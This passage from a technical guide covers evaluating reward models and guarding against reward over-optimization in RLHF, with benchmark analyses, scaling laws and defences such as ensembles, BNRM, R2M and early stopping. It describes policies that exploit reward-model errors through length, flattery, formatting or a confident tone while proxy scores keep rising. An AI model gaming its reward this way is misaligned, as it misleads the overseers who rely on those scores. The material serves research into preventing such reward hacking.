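The same reasoning can save labels when comparing two reward models. Both models score thousands of unlabelled pairs, and annotators label only the pairs that the models order differently. If the models disagree on 9% of 5,000 pairs, labelling those 450 pairs gives as precise a comparison as labelling all 5,000. The 450 labels give the difference between the two models' accuracies but not the accuracy of either model.

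### Errors in the test labels

Suppose annotators mislabel a share ε of the test pairs at random. The formula given earlier for votes under random flips also applies here, with the model's true accuracy a in place of the true share:

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × a + ε × (1 − a).

If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.2), a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and a perfect model scores only 80%. The noise also narrows the gap between models, so true accuracies of 90% and 80% become measured accuracies of 74% and 68%.

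A team that knows ε can reverse the formula:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Dividing by 1 − 2ε to correct for label errors magnifies the sampling error. With 500 pairs and 20% of the labels wrong, a corrected accuracy of 90% has an interval of ±6.4 points, compared with ±2.6 for clean labels. About 84 clean labels would give the same precision as these 500 noisy ones. The correction also requires an accurate ε. If the error rate is 15% instead of 20%, a measured accuracy of 74% corresponds to a true accuracy of 84%, not 90%.

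For training, labelling a new pair usually helps more than relabelling an old one. For testing, the difference is smaller. With 500 judgements and a 20% error rate, a team can label 500 pairs once, or have two people label each pair and a third settle disagreements. The second plan covers about 215 pairs and leaves about 10% of the labels wrong. If the annotators' errors are independent, its corrected interval is ±6.5 points, almost the same as for single labels. But the result is less sensitive to a wrong guess at the error rate ε, and the first two votes can be used to estimate ε. Neither plan removes a bias that all the annotators share, and a reward model with the same bias will score higher than it should.

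### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks come already labeled. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

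| Domain | Prompts | What the wrong answers do | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors, some induced on purpose | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reach a wrong result | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Mostly comply where they should refuse | Rubrics, then a manual check |
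| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different question | A manual check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Give a wrong answer to a question with several right ones | A manual check |

A Ties prompt might ask for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones.

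Choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. *RM-OPD* (2026) treats each four-answer item as three comparisons, all of which the model must get right. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, independently of the others, it would pass only 73% of the items. This helps explain why leading models score 20 or more points lower on these items than on the original RewardBench.

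The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as 495 focus prompts. By the sampling formula, an overall score of 84% has an interval of roughly ±2 points, while the same model's instruction-following score can be off by about 7. The average can also make a failure hard to see, because a 30-point drop in one domain lowers it by only 5. In *VERA* (2026), an 8B judge got only 49.6% of safety items right after repeated updates. A short round of training on 900 selected comparisons raised this to 86.9%.

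*VERA*, *RM-OPD* and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), among others, still used RewardBench 2 in late 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that it still separates the best models, while the lab's *RewardBench* page lists the original as saturated. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes two newer benchmarks, Long-form RewardBench for document-length answers and Personalized RewardBench for the preferences of individual users.

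Any public test can leak into training data or influence how developers choose that data. Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) checked for signs of this in JudgeBench, a benchmark of factual and logical correctness. One group of its questions tells the model to repeat its answer letter five times. Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct. The score of the Skywork 8B model with the most training data fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while the scores of four related models fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points. This suggests that the model had overfitted to the format, but a result from only 154 questions does not prove that Skywork trained on the test. RewardBench 2 was not included in the experiment, but its data are just as public.

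### What a RewardBench 2 score predicts

Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices. They used a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger ones often got most of the 16 right, so the reward model's choice made little difference.

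They also used PPO to train the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a Tulu backbone and matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
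| Two with a Tulu backbone but other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three with a Llama Instruct backbone | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but among the nine good ones, a higher score did not lead to a better policy. The highest-scoring model was the best at picking answers but improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct both derive from Llama 3.1 8B, so a reward model may be a poor match for a policy even when they share a base model.

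Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model onto their own backbone instead of downloading the model. The evidence covers only one policy and three reward models on another backbone, so it is a good reason to test a downloaded model before using it, but not to rule it out.

High correlations also depend on including some very bad models. Across Malik's 17 models, RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with the human-preference half of PPE, another benchmark. Wang's post cites a correlation of 0.03 from Skywork's comparison of reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found that among the best models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

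### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to one prompt. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below the average, so if all the answers score almost the same, the policy hardly changes.

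Suppose a policy writes four answers of increasing quality. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.496, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.504. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second has a variance 10,000 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

In this example, the minimum time is about 22 times longer with the second model. A proof for a simplified policy also shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misorders nearly every pair can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

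The experiments tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B, with an existing reward model standing in for the true reward. They compared reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback answers, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
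| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of the true reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. On UltraFeedback, after one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. Averaging variance and accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to have low variance.

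A reward model with high variance can still train a policy poorly. In a second experiment, a public 2B reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with them. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because true reward levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and may then fall. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice.

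In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the 8B rubric probe was more accurate than the 1.7B probe on fixed answers (0.864 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect), but it trained a worse policy, which scored 0.506 against 0.643. In eight groups of answers sampled late in training, the 8B probe scored every answer above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so it can turn meaningless differences into full-sized updates. However, the near-constant scores may be a result of the failure as well as a cause, since the policy could have learned to write answers that the probe overrated.

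### An inexpensive test routine

A team can run the following checks with about 700 human judgements, which would cost about $900 at Banerjee's price. RewardBench 2 is a useful filter to run first, because it takes about eight minutes for an 8B reward model on the kind of GPU Malik and colleagues used.

**Score spread.** This check needs no labels and shows whether a reward model gives nearly identical scores to different answers to the same prompt. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 200 new prompts, and the reward model scores them all. Since the scale of the scores is arbitrary, a good yardstick for their spread is the score gap between a normal answer and a spoiled version of it, such as one cut off halfway. A reward model can pass this check even if its scores vary for a bad reason.

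In a test on fresh pairs, two people compare two randomly chosen policy answers to each prompt, and a third settles disagreements. At a true accuracy of 70%, the corrected result has an interval of about ±8 points. That is narrow enough to detect a drop like the one in Razin's experiment, from 76.2% on UltraFeedback to 58.7% on the policy's own answers. Using only the policy's answers also avoids the slight bias Malik and colleagues found toward text from the reward model's own backbone family. But random pairs seldom include the rare answers that get high scores by mistake.

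The first two votes on each pair show how often annotators agree, which determines how far to correct the measured accuracy. Comparing these votes can't detect mistakes that both annotators tend to make.

The same test labels can be used to check whether accuracy rises with the margin and roughly matches the predicted probabilities. This can reveal when wrong training labels have shrunk the margins, which accuracy alone would not show. If 200 pairs are divided into three groups, each group's accuracy has an interval of about ±11 points, so only large errors can be detected. Wrong test labels also pull the measured accuracy towards 50%, which can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

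To check whether a reward model favors longer answers, the team compares its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won. With 100 pairs of each kind, a gap between 80% and 50% is far too large to be chance. RM-Bench provides a similar test for style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a 27B Skywork model that scored 88.9% on RM-Bench's easy pairs and 42.1%, worse than guessing, on its hard ones. Neither test would catch a preference for flattery.

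**Best-of-N.** For 100 of the prompts, a small trusted panel compares the highest-scoring of the 16 answers with a random one, without knowing which is which. This tests the reward model's actual choices, so it is more informative than agreement on fixed answers, which failed to rank the graders in the rubric experiments. The top-scoring answer needs at least 61 wins out of 100 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A hundred comparisons can easily confirm a large improvement. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, researchers preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe 72 times and its starting model 6 times.

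Human judges are the safest choice for a panel that labels test pairs. If the panel includes language models, it should exclude the one that labelled the training data, because that model would share the reward model's biases. Each model should also judge every pair in both orders, since the trained judges in *VERA* gave the same verdict in both orders on only 86% to 90% of pairs. Extra votes from the same model add little. Combining three judgements lowered an 8B judge's accuracy from 62.0% to 60.6% and raised a 14B judge's from 62.8% to 64.2%.

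Best-of-N can miss failures that appear only later in training, because it chooses among answers the policy already writes. The team should therefore save some of its labelling budget for checks during training.

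## Keeping a cheap reward model reliable while a policy is trained against it

A reward model can pass every test before policy training and still fail during it, because the policy keeps changing its answers to earn higher scores. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. High-scoring answers then tend to be both better than average and overrated:

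gain in true quality = gain in score × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the errors. If V is 1 and E is 0.5, answers that score 3 points above average are only 2 points better on average.

Errors of this kind waste some of the training effort, but quality still rises with the score. Quality falls when the errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the training comparisons. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout a training set in which no answer exceeded 300 words. The reward model then learns to favour length, and the policy learns to write 2,000 words where 200 would be better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) think this second effect explains most of the falls in quality they measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

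### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score during training. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

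Two formulas fit the gold score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so its square root, d, is 1.35 for N = 16 and 2.43 for N = 1,000.

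The best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and falls to zero at d = 4. In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from tests with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

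Policies could be optimized further against larger proxies before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score, though less regularly than increasing its size. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones did not. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. This threshold may be specific to the old GPT-3 backbones, since the linear probes described earlier learned something useful from 500 labels.

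A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Later tests of the law

DPO shows the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgements. The reinforcement-learning formula fit the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

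Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. The bound from Aouad and colleagues, described earlier, implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit prevents some of the improvement the reward model could support, and a looser one risks over-optimization. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is roughly log N − 1, ten times as many comparisons should support about ten times as many candidates.

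For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit the results almost as well as the predicted square root of the logarithm. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training, so the rule suggests how to adjust a KL limit as the data grow but does not give a limit for PPO.

### Penalising disagreement

One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

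| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Answer B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.65 | 0.75 |

Answer B wins on the mean but loses once the program subtracts one standard deviation. With the general form

cautious score = mean − c × standard deviation,

the order reverses when c exceeds about 0.26. Taking the lowest of the three scores also favours A. Either rule makes the policy more cautious, and some of the unusual answers that it marks down will be good ones.

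The reward models need a common zero point for this to work. Adding 10 to all of model 3's scores would leave its preferences unchanged but raise the standard deviations to 5.9 and 6.6. The ensemble loss in *RewardUQ* includes a term that keeps scores centred near zero. A team can also take each model's average score across the answers to a prompt and subtract it from that model's score for each answer.

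*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of very small reward models (44 million parameters each) trained on data with 25% label noise. The ensembles, combined with a small KL penalty, kept the policy's performance close to its peak over 10,000 steps of PPO. The paper concludes that ensembling removes the need for early stopping, and found similar benefits with 35% noise.

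### Errors that all members share

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward model ensembles reduced over-optimization, but policies still learned to exploit errors that every member made.

Adding members to an ensemble cannot remove the errors they all share. Suppose a single reward model's errors have a variance of 1, half of it common to all members and half specific to each. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and no number of members can bring it below 0.5. The standard deviation across members reflects only the specific half, so a penalty based on it does not correct for a shared error that makes all five overrate an answer.

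Ensemble members share fewer errors when they are more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models whose backbones were pretrained separately than from ones that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A small team cannot pretrain backbones, but it can download them from different families. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, reports that making an ensemble more diverse raised its average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. Plain averaging worked about as well as weighting the members by their accuracy.

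Different backbones do not help with a bias in the labels, however, because every member learns from the same comparisons.

### Cheaper ensembles

The table compares four ways to combine five reward models built on LLaMA 7B. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for full fine-tuning, LoRA and frozen backbones.

| Method | Training time, 10,000 comparisons | Weights in memory for scoring | Backbone runs per answer | Measures disagreement |
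|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full reward models | 4.5 hours | 67 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Five LoRA adapters | 3 hours | 13.6 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Five heads on a frozen backbone | 18 minutes | 13.4 GB | 1 | Yes |
| Average of five LoRA models' weights | 3 hours | 13.4 GB | 1 | No |

A LoRA ensemble saves memory because all its members share one copy of the backbone. As *Soft Specialists* (2026) explains, the members can also run in parallel as one larger batch. This takes less time but saves little computation, because each adapter changes the activations that reach later layers.

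Ensemble members that share a backbone may become too similar. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles of policies, keeps them different by using a separate learning rate for the adapters. *RewardUQ* instead penalises each head for moving far from its own random starting point.

*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of small neural heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian linear head, and no method was best in every setting. The starting backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the backbone frozen did much better with a Skywork reward model than with a general Qwen3 model, while LoRA and dropout were less sensitive to the backbone.

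The Bayesian linear head had the best results in most settings. It needs only one set of weights and estimates the uncertainty of an answer's score as √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where z is the answer's feature vector and H is close to the information matrix used for choosing pairs. The uncertainty is high when the training comparisons contain little information about the features in z. The head is a good first choice for a team with stored activations, although *RewardUQ* did not test any of these methods in policy training.

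Weight averaging is the easiest method to use after training, since it leaves a single reward model. For linear heads on the same frozen backbone, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of their scores. For LoRA, *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) writes each member's change to a weight matrix as a product BA. Averaging these products averages the members' weights, whereas averaging the B and A matrices separately also mixes one member's B with another's A. Weight averaging can reduce individual members' errors, but it doesn't show when they disagree. *RewardUQ* did not include it, so it is unclear how it compares with the low-compute ensembles.

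### A reward head that discards weak features

An ordinary reward head can add or subtract thousands of features, including ones that only happen to go with good answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace it with a head that computes

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where each θ measures how strongly a feature is present in the answer and each Φ is that feature's weight for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. The method, called BNRM, learns a probability distribution for each one and penalises distributions that stray from a prior favouring values near zero. A feature keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

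Duan and colleagues trained reward models on a Gemma 2B backbone with LoRA:

| Reward model | Held-out pairs, 40,000 training pairs | RewardBench, 40,000 training pairs | RewardBench, 400,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 72.5% | 73.2% |

BNRM did better with 40,000 pairs than the ordinary reward model did with 400,000. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. With 40,000 training pairs and 40% label noise, the highest level tested, BNRM performed about as well as the ordinary model did with 10% to 20% noise. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

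These gains are smaller when the starting model is stronger. On the newer Gemma 2 2B, the RewardBench gain with 40,000 pairs was 4.0 points instead of 8.0, and on an 8B Skywork reward model it was 0.5 points, from 93.1% to 93.6%. BNRM therefore looks most useful for a team that trains its own small reward model on few or noisy labels.

The evidence from policy training is weaker. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy trained with PPO against BNRM beat its starting model on 50% of Arena-Hard prompts and lost on 22%. Two human experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time on average and the starting model 31%, but they judged only 50 pairs. Beating the starting model does not show that BNRM trains a better policy than an ordinary reward model would.

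### Updating the reward model without new labels

The methods so far leave the reward model unchanged while the policy moves. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a small part of it at every training step. Their method, R2M, works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the program keeps the policy's last-layer activations, which it has already computed.
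2. A small attention module extracts information from those activations. The program mixes the result with the reward model's own final-token vector, and the reward head scores the mixture. The share from the policy's activations grows during training.
3. After each policy update, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group become a new training pair. The attention module and reward head train on these pairs, while the backbone stays frozen.

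The training loss combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a term that widens the score gaps between answers in a group, because answers tend to become more alike late in training and their scores move closer together.

Huang and colleagues used an 8B Skywork reward model and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

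| Training method | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Updating only the reward head | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. With untrained attention modules, the policies turned out worse than with a fixed reward model, so the policy's activations are useful only after the module has been trained to use them.

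The third step is risky because R2M uses the reward model's own scores as labels. If the reward model overrates flattery, the most flattering answer becomes the winner, and training can strengthen the mistake. Accuracy rose, which suggests that such mistakes did not dominate in these runs. However, the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and other models, not the policy, wrote the answers. A team that uses R2M still needs people to compare some of the policy's new answers.

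### Spending new labels on the latest answers

New human labels can correct errors that the reward model cannot detect by itself. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. If a team retrains the reward model at regular intervals, dividing policy training into k rounds of equal distance, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

The increase is 0.69 × β × d with two rounds, 1.39 × β × d with four and 2.08 × β × d with eight, so each doubling of the rounds adds about 0.69 × β × d. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good on the policy's current answers as the first was on the original ones, which is optimistic when each round adds few labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

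*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by requesting them only when an ensemble disagrees. At each step, the latest policy generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of the ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are split, the program sends a pair of answers to the labeller. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble labels the pair itself.

The policy trains with DPO on labels from both the labeller and the ensemble, but the ensemble trains only on the labeller's. Singhal and colleagues exclude the ensemble's own labels because training on them could gradually corrupt it. R2M carries the same risk.

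| Policy | Labels used by AERO | Labels used by SEA | Win rate, AERO | Win rate, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31,500 | 45,300 | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27,300 | 45,300 | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18,300 | 27,300 | 44.4% | 44.4% |

SEA is the closest earlier method. The win rates are length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2. AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels for about the same quality or slightly better. In a control on the 1B policy, sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random produced a worse policy at every label budget, so the benefit depended on which prompts were labelled. The labeller was a reward model whose judgements were always consistent, so the saving could be smaller with human labels.

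These budgets are far beyond a team that can afford 300 labels during training, or about $390 at Banerjee's price. Such a team could pause twice and buy 150 labels each time. A reasonable split at each pause would be:

- 100 comparisons between the current policy and the starting model, to check whether true quality is still rising
- 25 pairs on which the ensemble disagrees
- 25 pairs that set the highest-scoring answer to a prompt against a random one, to catch errors that all members share

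The team can add the last 50 pairs to the training set, but not the 100 test comparisons. If it has stored the earlier activations, it can then refit the reward heads in seconds. Since 50 pairs would be only 1% of a set of 5,000, they should carry extra weight. This split follows from the weaknesses described above, but the experiments did not test such small budgets.

### Stopping early and limiting length

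Early stopping is the protection that takes the least compute, because it only requires saving checkpoints of the policy during training and choosing one of them. A KL penalty may have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty just made the gold score level off earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, so it is not a reason to drop the penalty. But a team with a limited budget can get more from comparing several checkpoints than from repeating the run with different penalties.

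A length penalty lowers the reward for long answers, which reward models often overrate. The policy can still exploit other errors in the reward model, for example by using formatting, flattery or a confident tone. In the DPO experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

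### Rufus-Air: a downloaded reward model in practice

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an assistant from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, without buying new human labels. The team trained it in eight stages, starting with those whose rewards are hard to exploit, such as checked answers in mathematics and code. Training against a learned reward model came last, to minimize the time the policy spent training on a reward it could exploit.

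The team used Skywork's 8B reward model, built on Qwen3, as published. Its main decision was which prompts to use with the model. HelpSteer3's varied prompts were hard for the reward model to score reliably, and training on them lowered the policy's performance in science and instruction following. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable for the same reason. Training on unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF worsened coding and instruction following, so the team removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise defective answers and kept 75,815 prompts. It did not train on the human preference labels.

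The policy wrote new answers to these prompts, and GRPO trained it on the raw Skywork scores with a linear length penalty. The penalty lowered the reward of an overlong answer only if its score was positive, but the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The same reward model gave the preferred answers an average score of 17.1 in the Arena dataset and −4.2 in HH-RLHF, so such a penalty may apply to some kinds of prompt much more than to others. Subtracting the average score for each prompt and penalising every overlong answer would avoid this.

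The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29. On Arena-Hard v2, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, this last stage changed the win rates as follows:

| Arena-Hard v2 | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |

The other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. The policy and the reward model came from different model families, so the mismatch Malik and colleagues warn about does not always spoil training. The creative writing score was still below the 60.3% achieved by the official assistant built from the same base model. Chang and colleagues did not try a reward model tuned for style.

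The recipe is good evidence that a downloaded 8B reward model can improve a much larger policy in a short final stage. It does not show how much the length penalty or the order of the stages contributed, and Chang and colleagues say only that this order worked, not that it is the best one.

Their monitoring could also miss a decline in quality. Every five steps, the team measured the Skywork score on the same Arena-Hard prompts it later used to report the gains. That score can keep rising after true quality has peaked, as the proxy scores did in Gao's experiments. A team that copies the recipe should therefore have people compare the checkpoints' answers to choose between them. At Banerjee's price, comparing two checkpoints on 100 new prompts would cost about $130.
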